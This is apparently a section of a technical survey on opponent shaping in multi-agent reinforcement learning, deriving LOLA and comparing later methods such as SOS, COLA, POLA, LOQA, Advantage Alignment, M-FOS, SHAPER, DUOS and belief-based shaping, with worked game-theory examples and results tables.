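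Chakraborty and Sen (2008), in *MB-AIM-FSI*, turned this kind of steering into an ordinary planning problem. A simple gradient learner's next policy depends only on the two players' current policies, so the state can consist of those policies instead of the whole history of play. Reinforcement learning can then find the best long-run way to steer the learner.

The game of Chicken shows what an agent can gain by planning for its opponent's learning. In this version, both players earn 3 if both give way and 1 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player earns 4 and the other earns 2. Suppose the learner gives way 30 per cent of the time. Giving way then earns the agent 2.3 and holding firm earns 1.9, so a best responder gives way. The learner gradually learns to hold firm, which leaves the best responder with 2 a round. If the agent holds firm instead, the learner gives way 1 percentage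 point more often each round. Over the first 20 rounds, the agent earns about 4 points less in total than it would by best responding to the learner's current policy each round. After that, holding firm is also the best response, and the agent eventually earns 4 a round.

Chakraborty and Sen's agent learned to hold firm when the learner gave way at least about 20 per cent of the time. When the learner gave way less often, the agent itself gave way, which they attributed to approximation error in its value estimates. They also tested the agent on all 57 structurally distinct two-player, two-action games in which the players disagree about the best outcome. Against a learner from the same family as WoLF-PHC, the agent did better in most of these games than a copy of the learner did.

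In matching pennies, though, the agent earned 0 on average, while Chang and Kaelbling's agent won on average. The two opponents learn differently. A gradient learner takes larger steps the more one-sided its opponent's play is. If the steps are small, an agent loses exactly as much while pushing it away from playing each action half the time as it can win back afterwards. PHC takes the same size step however slightly one action is better than the other, so an agent can mislead it while losing little.

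### Deriving the LOLA rule

A planner can search over the opponent's possible policies when each policy is a single probability, but not when it is a neural network, which may have thousands of weights. LOLA replaces the search with a formula for one step of the opponent's learning.

Agent 1 assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step, Δθ2 = η · ∇θ2V2. The symbol ∇θ2V2 is the *gradient* of V2, the list of rates at which V2 changes with each number in θ2. If the step is small, agent 1's return after it is approximately

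V1(θ1, θ2) + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇θ2V1(θ1, θ2),

where the second term multiplies each change in the opponent's parameters by its effect on agent 1's return, and adds up the results. Agent 1 needs to know how this total changes with θ1. Both factors in the second term depend on θ1, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the dependence through the opponent's step. This gives the LOLA rule:

θ1 ← θ1 + δ · ∇θ1V1 + δη · (∇θ2V1)ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2V2.

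Its parts are:

- δ, agent 1's own step size, and η, the step size it assumes for the opponent;
- ∇θ1V1, the direction that a naive learner would follow;
- ∇θ2V1, how much agent 1 would gain or lose from each possible change in the opponent's policy;
- ∇θ1∇θ2V2, a table of how each of agent 1's parameters affects the direction in which the opponent learns.

In the factory example, the three gradients are −x, 2 and 1. The rule changes x by δ(2η − x), so x stops changing at 2η, as before.

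Foerster and colleagues leave out the term (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2V1, which is, to a first approximation, the correction that Zhang and Lesser add to the naive gradient. Each method therefore uses a different half of the full derivative. The two halves are identical in two-player zero-sum games, where V2 equals −V1, and in games where the players have exactly the same interests. In matching pennies, for example, both come to −8η(2x − 1), which always pulls x back towards one half. To this approximation, the difference between predicting an opponent's learning and influencing it matters only in games where the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

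### Why the rule leads to tit-for-tat

LOLA can't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma either. The opponent gains 1 point by defecting whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't influence what the opponent learns, and ∇θ1∇θ2V2 is zero. In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its next move depend on the opponent's last one. Suppose it cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and q after the opponent defects. For simplicity, suppose also that the opponent cooperates with a single probability c, which it adjusts by naive learning.

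Each time the opponent cooperates, it gives up 1 point but raises the probability that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by p − q. Agent 1's cooperation is worth 2 points to the opponent, so the opponent gains by cooperating if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.96, p − q has to be above 0.52.

Now let p, q and c all start at 0.5, with η at 0.01. The table shows how fast agent 1's objective rises or falls as it raises p or q:

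| Agent 1's objective | Slope for p | Slope for q |
|---|---|---|
| Return against the opponent's current policy | −12 | −12 |
| Return against its predicted next policy (c = 0.25) | −6 | −18 |
| LOLA | +12 | −36 |

With either of the first two objectives, agent 1 lowers both probabilities and ends up always defecting. With LOLA, it raises p and lowers q, moving towards tit-for-tat. LOLA's extra term for p is η · 50 · 48 = 24, where 50 is the rate at which agent 1's return rises with c, and 48 is the rate at which raising p strengthens the opponent's incentive to cooperate.

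The first step does not guarantee that agent 1 reaches tit-for-tat. Once the opponent always cooperates, agent 1 could score higher by cooperating less, and in this simplified game p stays at 1 only if η is above about 0.019. If agent 1 assumed a smaller step for its opponent, it would start to defect again.

### The experiments

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in repeated matching pennies. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With so few numbers, they could calculate the returns exactly:

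V1 = p0ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r1,

where p0 gives the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, P gives the probabilities of moving from one outcome to another, I is the identity matrix and r1 lists agent 1's payoffs.

Larger games have no such formula, so they also tested a version that estimates the gradients from batches of 4,000 games. The difficult part is the table ∇θ1∇θ2V2, which this version estimates by averaging

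Σ_t γ^t · r2_t · (Σ_(l≤t) ∇θ1 log π1(a1_l | s_l)) (Σ_(l≤t) ∇θ2 log π2(a2_l | s_l))ᵀ

over the games. Here r2_t is the opponent's reward at step t, and a1_l and a2_l are the two agents' actions at step l. Each reward counts in favour of those combined changes in the two policies that would have made the preceding moves more likely. The estimate is correct on average because the two agents choose their actions independently.

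The table gives results for pairs of identical learners, with 50 training runs for each pair:

| Both agents use | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat (%) | Return per round | Matching pennies: equilibrium (%) | Spread of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact | 20.8 | −1.98 | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0 | −1.06 | 98.8 | 0.02 |
| Naive learning, estimated gradients | 20.0 | −1.98 | 13.2 | 0.19 |
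| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4 | −1.17 | 93.2 | 0.06 |

Mutual cooperation earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2, so the average returns show that LOLA agents cooperated most of the time and naive learners hardly ever did. The 20.8 per cent figure for naive learners is misleading, and return is the more reliable measure here. If a fifth of those pairs had cooperated, their average return would have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98.

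In matching pennies, all four pairs averaged 0, as they must in a symmetric zero-sum game. The naive learners learned nearly deterministic strategies that an opponent could easily exploit, and their results varied widely between runs. LOLA agents settled on playing each side with probability one half. This is consistent with the correction term, which moves each player back towards one half whenever it favours one side.

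Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a tournament against earlier learning algorithms, including Q-learning, joint-action learning, PHC and WoLF-PHC. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, where players can gain by cooperating, but came near the middle in matching pennies.

### Does it pay to look further ahead?

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, and this is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *Second-order LOLA* assumes instead that the opponent uses LOLA, which requires third derivatives. If it exploited ordinary LOLA, agents would have a reason to add ever more layers. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with exact returns. The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round against the agent in each column:

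| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not tested |

LOLA earned more against each opponent than the other learning rules tested. A naive learner therefore does better by switching to LOLA, but a LOLA agent gains nothing by switching to the second-order version. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign, though not proof, that LOLA may be a stable choice among gradient-based learning rules. They expected that an adversary that searched more widely might be able to exploit it.

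When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would have done, but neither did as well as two LOLA agents together. The LOLA agent earned more than its opponent (−1.28 against −1.54), so shaping an opponent towards cooperation can also mean getting it to accept the smaller share.

### When the opponent's policy is unknown

A LOLA agent has to know its opponent's parameters, rewards, type of learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues removed the need to know the parameters by having the agent infer the opponent's policy, which brings opponent modelling back into the method. Later shaping methods also drop some of these requirements.

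The agent looks for the parameters θ̂2 that make the opponent's observed actions most likely, and puts them into the LOLA rule in place of the true θ2. It keeps refitting them to the latest data because the opponent keeps changing. The agent then uses this model of the opponent's present behaviour to calculate how the opponent will learn.

They tested this in the *Coin Game*, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A new coin appears when an agent picks up the previous one. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Defection means taking coins of the other agent's colour, which requires a series of moves rather than a single choice. The agents' policies were small neural networks with memory.

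| Both agents use | Coins of their own colour (%) | Joint points per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | about 50 | 0 |
| LOLA, opponent's parameters known | about 80 | 0.6 |
| LOLA, opponent's policy inferred | about 60 | 0.2 |

The last column follows from the rules of the game, because each coin adds 1 point and each coin of the wrong colour also takes 2 away. LOLA agents that had to infer each other's policies still cooperated more than naive learners, but their gain was only a third of that of LOLA agents that didn't have to infer them.

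One reason is that observed behaviour doesn't determine a network's parameters. Two networks that differ only in the order of their internal units behave identically, so the agent can fit the opponent's actions perfectly and still have the wrong θ2. Foerster and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the noise this adds to the gradients, which makes them less accurate and more variable. A model that predicts the opponent's actions is enough to compute a best response, but LOLA also has to predict how learning will change the opponent's policy, which depends on how the opponent represents that policy.

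An agent may not know its opponent's rewards either. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) studies games whose payoffs have several parts, such as the price, delivery time and features of a software contract. Both agents see all the parts, but neither knows how the other weighs them, so an agent can't calculate V2 or the direction in which its opponent will learn.

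Rădulescu and colleagues have the agent learn that direction from experience. The agent estimates the opponent's policy from action counts, then trains a *Gaussian process* to predict the opponent's next learning step from both agents' current policies. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that works with few samples and estimates its own uncertainty. Because the agent's own policy is one of the inputs, the agent can predict how the opponent's step would change if it acted differently, as LOLA does.

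In games that had Nash equilibria, an agent that modelled its opponent was more likely to reach the equilibrium it preferred if the opponent did no modelling. Other games had no equilibrium because the agents valued the parts of their payoffs in non-linear combinations. In those games, learning awareness still let the agents settle on approximate equilibria.

### What "aware" means in other work

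"Aware" was used in a weaker sense before LOLA. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) calls an algorithm opponent-aware if it learns models of the other agents and plays some form of best response to them. An opponent-independent algorithm settles on its part of an equilibrium whatever the others do. Algorithms between these two categories track the others' changing behaviour without regard for whether play stabilises.

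By this definition, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners are aware, since they count their partner's actions and respond to the counts. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues put the same learners in the lowest of their five groups, which is for algorithms that ignore the problem of changing opponents. The two surveys agree about what the algorithm does, but Buşoniu and colleagues classify it by whether it represents the other agent at all, while Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify it by whether it allows for the other agent to change.

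Gallego and colleagues use "opponent aware" much as the 2008 survey does. In the revised version of their paper, they list LOLA and its successors as opponent-shaping methods, separately from opponent-modelling methods such as MBOM. They object that LOLA must know, or at least estimate, the opponent's policy parameters, whereas their own agents estimate the opponent's Q-values.

*Theory of mind*, the top group in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' classification, is also easy to confuse with opponent-awareness. It includes interactive POMDPs and level-k reasoning, which their table lists as designed for opponents that don't adapt. An agent can therefore reason through several layers of beliefs without accounting for the opponent's learning. A LOLA agent does account for it, but assumes that the opponent has no model of how the agent will change and follows a simple learning rule that the agent's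 own behaviour can influence.

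## Shaping methods after LOLA

LOLA looks ahead one learning step, assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, and needs to know or estimate the opponent's parameters and rewards. Each of these conditions caused problems, and most later shaping methods aim to remove at least one of them. The first problem discovered was that two LOLA agents can drive each other away from an equilibrium they have already reached.

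### Pushing too hard

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. They push on the pedals with forces x and y, and each tries to minimise a loss:

L1 = (x + y)² − 2x, and L2 = (x + y)² − 2y.

The tandem moves smoothly if the forces cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1, where their losses average 0. A LOLA rider expects the other to ease off if it pushes harder. Both push harder, neither eases off, and they settle at

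x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α),

where α is the step size. With α at 0.1 this comes to 4/3, and the average loss rises to 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call the behaviour "arrogant". Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but make learning slower.

Their remedy, *Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS), uses both halves of the full derivative: Zhang and Lesser's correction, which predicts the opponent's next step, and LOLA's, which steers it. SOS multiplies the steering half by a weight p between 0 and 1, recomputed at every update. It lowers p when steering would turn the update against the direction that prediction alone gives, and when the agents' own gradients become small, as they do near an equilibrium. If the gradients have a combined length of 0.05, p is at most 0.05², or 0.0025, so the agents barely steer each other.

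Letcher and colleagues proved that, in games with any number of players and smooth payoffs, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts near one and takes small enough steps. A stable fixed point is roughly a point where every agent's own gradient is zero and small disturbances don't grow. Across 300 runs on the tandem game, SOS averaged a loss of 0, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it did as well as LOLA, mostly learning tit-for-tat. The guarantee covers bad fixed points as well as good ones, so Letcher and colleagues applied the second rule only when the gradients were very small, to keep SOS from settling at a poor one.

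### When both agents are shaping

Adding layers of reasoning does not necessarily fix LOLA's failure in the tandem game, although a natural explanation for that failure was that each rider wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. With a step size of 1 and the riders' forces already satisfying x + y = 1, a naive learner leaves its force unchanged, a LOLA agent raises it by 4, a second-order agent by 12 and a third-order agent by 28.

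Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, look for a pair of updates that are right about each other. They train two neural networks, f1 and f2, whose outputs are the agents' updates, until

f1(θ1, θ2) = −α · ∇θ1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2)),

and the same holds for f2 with the roles swapped. Each agent then takes the correct gradient step given the update that the other will really make.

The riders still push too hard. Solving these equations for the tandem game with α at 0.1 gives x + y ≈ 1.17 and an average loss of 0.2, which is better than LOLA's 4/9 but worse than the 0 of naive learners. Each rider now predicts the other's reaction correctly but still tries to exploit it. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can fail to preserve stable fixed points, so LOLA's false assumption about the other learner was not the cause of this failure, or at least not the only one. They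 regard this as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

Consistency did have other benefits. COLA converged with larger assumed step sizes than LOLA, and it was the only method that reliably reached the fair outcome in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 and the other can reject the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. With a small assumed step size, every method ended at 8–2. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, all the methods defected at a step size of 0.03, while COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat at 1.0. When the assumed step size is small, an agent expects its opponent's policy to hardly change, so it has little reason to try to influence it.

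### Same behaviour, different update

Suppose one program cooperates with probability σ(θ) and another with probability σ(2φ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Both can represent the same policies, but a small gradient step with the same learning rate changes the probability four times as much in the second program. This affects LOLA twice, because the agent takes a gradient step itself and also models one by its opponent.

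Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that how a policy is parameterized can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. LOLA learns tit-for-tat with policies defined by five probabilities. When they re-expressed the parameters through an invertible matrix, which leaves the set of possible policies unchanged, LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks as policies, it often ended in constant defection.

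Their method, POLA, measures steps by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for the new policy that maximises

(its return against the opponent's updated policy) − β · D(old policy, new policy),

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and β sets the penalty for changing them. It assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. Zhao and colleagues proved that two networks that behave alike will still behave alike after the update, provided the best new policy is unique.

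This removes an obstacle that Foerster and colleagues met when their agents had to infer each other's policies. Observed actions don't reveal an opponent's weights, but POLA can use any network that behaves like the opponent. In the experiments, POLA learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including when agents had to infer their opponents' policies. But the exact update is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many gradient steps, differentiating through simulated updates of the opponent.

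### Shaping through the opponent's values

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) drops the simulated updates. It assumes that the opponent chooses action b in state s with probability proportional to e^Q2(s, b), where Q2(s, b) is the value of that action to the opponent. That value depends on how the agent will react, so the agent can change the opponent's behaviour by changing its own reactions.

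In the prisoner's dilemma with γ at 0.96, the opponent loses 1 point now by cooperating. If the agent ignores the opponent's moves, cooperation is worth 1 point less than defection, and the opponent cooperates 27 per cent of the time. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperation earns the opponent an extra 2 · 0.96 points in the next round, so it is worth 0.92 points more than defection, and the opponent cooperates about 72 per cent of the time. A LOQA agent follows the gradient of this probability.

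In a small version of the Coin Game, LOQA agents earned 0.3 per step against each other, close to the 0.35 of two unconditional cooperators. Against an agent that took every coin, they lost 0.05 per step, compared with 0.03 for POLA. LOQA trained in 2 hours on a single graphics processor, while POLA took 8 hours.

*Advantage Alignment* reduces the idea to a correction of one number. A move's *advantage* is how much better it is than the player's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A1. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace this with

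A\*_t = A1_t + βγ · (Σ_(k<t) γ^(t−k) · A1_k) · A2_t,

where A2_t is the opponent's advantage in round t and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most, and so measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. Its sign determines whether the agent should favour moves that help the opponent:

| How the game has gone for the agent | Moves that help the opponent become | Moves that hurt the opponent become |
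|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | more likely | less likely |
| Worse than expected | less likely | more likely |

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent, with β at 1 and γ at 0.96. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + (1 × 0.96 × 2 × 1) = 1.42, and the agent learns to cooperate more in such situations. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.42 and it learns to cooperate less. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the second case as an update that works against the opponent's objective.

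Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a product of the two agents' advantages, under a condition on how the opponent's policy is parameterised. LOQA's term differs from theirs only by a scaling factor. They also proved that this correction vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push agents away from one as LOLA can. For the same reason, it gives two agents who always defect no push towards cooperation.

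In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. The hardest test was *Commons Harvest*, where seven agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the tested agent shared the field with two exploiters. Scores were scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent trained to exploit gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested only the best of ten training runs, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

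The correction also works with more than two players if it is summed over all the others. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used it in a simulation of five companies and three investors facing climate risk over a century. Agents trained with the correction ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners while spending less on preventing climate damage. But the simulation became a social dilemma only after the researchers made climate risk 70 times more responsive to that spending. At the original setting, even extreme rewards for green investment hardly changed what the agents did.

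Neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment needs the opponent's parameters, but both estimate the opponent's values from its rewards, so the agent has to know those rewards. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce each method's published results before entering it in a tournament. They could not reproduce the results of LOQA or Advantage Alignment, so they left both out.

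### Learning over many updates

LOLA, POLA and LOQA all use a formula for how the opponent will respond. An agent can instead learn the opponent's response from experience, if its horizon includes many of the opponent's updates.

M-FOS (*model-free opponent shaping*, 2022) treats learning as a higher-level game, or *meta-game*. As Aghajohari and colleagues describe it, the state of the meta-game is the pair of current policies, a move is a change to the agent's own policy, and the reward is what the agent then earns in the ordinary game. The opponent can use any rule to update its policy between moves, and the agent uses reinforcement learning to find which moves earn the most reward in the long run. Chakraborty and Sen used the same kind of state in 2008, but each of their policies was a single probability. When policies are neural networks, the state has thousands of dimensions.

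SHAPER (2024) avoids this by giving the agent a memory that lasts from one match to the next. The agent acts on its own history, which contains evidence of how the opponent has been changing. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues followed in 2025 with *learning-aware policy gradients*, which also condition on the agent's history. An ordinary policy gradient credits a move with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, while a learning-aware one also counts rewards from later episodes, played after the opponent has updated.

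Suppose an agent loses 5 points in this episode by punishing a defection, and the opponent then learns to cooperate more, which brings the agent 2 extra points in each of the next ten episodes. The ordinary method counts only the loss of 5 and discourages the punishment, while the learning-aware method also counts the later 20 points, for a net gain of 15, and encourages it. Neither method requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule.

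These methods need opponents that learn quickly while the agent learns slowly. The training population therefore consists of naive learners, which update often, and *meta-learners*, which update once over a long stretch of play.

### Extortion

Such an agent usually learns to exploit a naive learner. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remembers only the previous round can force an unequal split of the gains in their own favour, which they called *extortion*.

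Adding 2 to each of the earlier payoffs makes the arithmetic easier. Each player now gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. An extortioner might cooperate 80 per cent of the time after the opponent has cooperated, and never after the opponent has defected. If the opponent cooperates in a share c of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.8c of them. In the long run the extortioner earns 2c − 0.8c = 1.2c a round and the opponent 1.6c − c = 0.6c.

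An extortioner's opponent does best by always cooperating, so a naive learner drifts towards that. The learner ends up with 0.6 a round, better than the 0 of mutual defection. The extortioner gets 1.2, more than the 1 a fair partner would get. Constant defection would give the extortioner 2 a round, but only until the learner stopped cooperating.

Two extortioners do badly together. The table shows what an agent earns per round with γ at 0.96, if both players cooperate in the first round and never cooperate after a defection:

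| After the other cooperates, the agent cooperates | Other always cooperates | Other answers cooperation 80% of the time | Other always answers cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1.19 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Withholding cooperation increases the agent's reward only in the first column, where the other player cooperates unconditionally. If the other player also makes its cooperation conditional, it punishes each occasional defection, and the agent gets a higher reward by always returning cooperation. Two extortioners who learn from playing each other therefore have a reason to become more generous, and if both do so, they arrive at tit-for-tat.

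According to Meulemans and colleagues, as summarised by Weis and colleagues, an agent first learns to extort by training against naive learners, which gets it out of mutual defection. It then learns to cooperate by training against other extortioners. On this view, an agent needs both kinds of opponent in training.

Lee and colleagues' results support the idea. They scored agents' earnings against copies of themselves on a scale where 0 is the worst tournament entrant and 1 the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored 0.005 after training against naive learners and 1.03 after a curriculum in which M-FOS agents increasingly met each other. In chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER both refused to give way. This works against a learner but does very badly when neither agent yields, and the two methods had the lowest self-play scores in that game.

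### Inferring the opponent makes an agent shapeable

Weis and colleagues asked in February 2026 whether the division into naive learners and meta-learners is necessary. A network with memory can adapt quickly within a single episode, as the in-context learners of earlier sections do, while its weights change slowly across episodes, so the same agent might be able to fill both roles.

They trained agents in 100-round episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

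They tried two training methods. *Advantage actor-critic* (A2C) is a standard reinforcement learning method that treats the other player as part of the environment. *Predictive policy improvement* (PPI) trains a network to predict the next observation, action and reward from the history so far. Since each observation records what both players did, the network includes an explicit model of the opponent. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its usual behaviour towards the moves that do better.

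Over ten training runs with different random seeds, both methods converged to mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Training condition | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Half random fixed policies, half learners, opponent unknown | Cooperation |
| Same mixture, but the agent is told who its opponent is | Mutual defection |
| Other learners only | Mutual defection |

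Training against the fixed policies teaches the agent to identify its opponent and play the best response, but it doesn't teach cooperation directly. If an opponent reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, cooperation gives a higher long-run payoff only when p − q is above one half. This holds for one in eight such opponents if p and q are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The opponents in the experiment also reacted to their own last move, so the true share may differ.

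Weis and colleagues tested the rest of the explanation in steps. They trained a PPI agent against the fixed policies alone, and it learned to identify each one and settle on the best response within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. The extortioner's reward was about 0.9 a round, or about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When they trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, within episodes and from one episode to the next.

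This connects opponent-awareness to the older problem of inferring an opponent's policy. An agent that does this from the opponent's moves will change its behaviour when those moves change, which lets the opponent influence it. If the agent is told in advance who it is facing, it no longer needs to infer the policy from moves, and the opponent loses this way of shaping its behaviour.

An alternative explanation for the result with known opponents is that the label lets an agent keep separate behaviour for fixed policies and for learners, so that nothing it learns from the first carries over to the second. The step-by-step experiments make the extortion account more plausible, but they don't rule this out. For PPI, removing the fixed policies also meant replacing its pretraining data with random moves, so that test changed two things at once. The A2C extortioners were also unstable, and some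 pairs reached cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. So far the evidence comes from one game with two actions.

### A learned update rule

M-FOS and SHAPER learn to shape, but they store what they learn about learning in a network that also plays the game. DUOS (Lee et al., November 2026) uses a separate network for each role. A small network plays, and a second network, frozen after training, determines how the first changes after each match of 20 rounds.

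In games with two actions, this update rule takes as input the agent's own payoffs and a few statistics for each possible outcome of the previous round: how often it came up, how often each player then chose each action, and what the agent earned. A one-round memory model keeps the same tally of the opponent's actions. The rule uses these numbers to adjust the agent's action probabilities. During play, it never receives the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards.

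Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches, with each lifetime starting from a random policy. At first, the agent played 40 per cent of its lifetimes against naive learners, 40 per cent against a copy of itself, and the rest against constant cooperators and constant defectors. Later they added opponents trained specifically to beat the current rule.

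In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds against DUOS, which itself cooperated in 16 per cent. To check that DUOS's changing policy caused the learner's cooperation, the matches were replayed with DUOS frozen after the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached almost complete mutual cooperation.

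The table gives tournament scores for the four methods that played all five games, where 0 is the worst entrant in a game and 1 the best:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
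| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of eight prisoner's dilemma pairings but came first because the ranking, as in Axelrod's tournaments, used total earnings.

DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself is less impressive than it looks, because in self-play Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the pair's average payoff. Each agent was therefore rewarded for its partner's success, which removes the dilemma that the other methods had to solve. For chicken and stag hunt, they reused the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma, but rules trained on those games did better. The Coin Game has too many states for the original design, so they used a rule that could only scale an ordinary learner's steps. It learned to leave the steps almost unchanged, so DUOS did no shaping there. DUOS needs no information about the opponent during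 play, but training the rule does.

### Shaping what others believe

An agent can influence an opponent's beliefs as well as its weights. In games with hidden roles, players watch each other to guess who is on which side, and a player can act to change those guesses. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, May 2026) applies LOLA's approach to these beliefs in a method called D-BOS.

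Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player makes a move that spies make 60 per cent of the time and loyal players 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the observer now thinks the player is a spy with probability 0.75. The 60 and 20 per cent come from the player's own policy, so the player can calculate how changing that policy would alter the observer's belief over k consecutive moves. A separate network estimates how much each combination of beliefs is worth to the player. Depending on the game's rewards, the player may learn to hide its role or to reveal it to allies.

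Sane and colleagues show that this has the same mathematical form as LOLA. Let η stand for whatever it is about the opponent that changes, and let J be the agent's return. The gradient for the agent's parameters θ1 is then

∂J/∂θ1 + (∇θ1 η)ᵀ ∇η J,

where the second term is the shaping. LOLA takes η to be the opponent's parameters and D-BOS takes it to be the observer's belief, which has only as many numbers as there are possible roles. The opponent doesn't have to learn anything between games. In that respect D-BOS is closer to the interactive POMDP, where agents also plan for the effect of their actions on other agents' beliefs.

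The table shows the percentage of games won in *Avalon*, a five-player game with two spies, and *Rescue-the-General*, in which one team hunts a general whom another tries to save:

| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shaping | 34.3 | 10.1 |
| PPO with a fixed reward for deception | 24.3 | 4.7 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 36.3 | 18.5 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 42.3 | 20.5 |
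| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 41.3 | 6.6 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead, separate estimate for each observer | 55.7 | – |

Rewarding deception for its own sake did worse than no shaping. The largest gain came from estimating each observer's point of view separately. This makes sense in Avalon, where a spy has to mislead some players while coordinating with another.

Looking further ahead can make the agent's belief estimates less accurate. The agent has to guess what each observer has seen, and Sane and colleagues prove that the resulting error can grow in proportion to k. This may explain the collapse at five steps in Rescue-the-General, where the guesses are harder because players see images. The results there are also noisy, with a standard error of 13.8 points on the 20.5. In a multi-player Coin Game, where roles keep changing, D-BOS gained little.

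All the opponents had trained alongside the agent, so nobody knows how well its signals would work on unfamiliar opponents, which may interpret the same moves differently. The experiments also left out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment, which the researchers judged too computationally demanding to run in these games.

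## Language models: predicting and influencing an opponent

A *large language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. Given the rules of a repeated game and the moves so far, it can write its next move without any training on that game. If it plays well, it may be predicting its opponent's moves, or its default way of playing may happen to work against that opponent.

*Hide-and-seek* is matching pennies with two places instead of two sides of a coin. The seeker gains a point by picking the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. If the opponent repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss, a player in either role can win every round after the first by alternating between the two places. In one set of 20 matches of 50 rounds each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 points against such an opponent every time. A player can get this score, with 49 wins and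 one loss, just by alternating.

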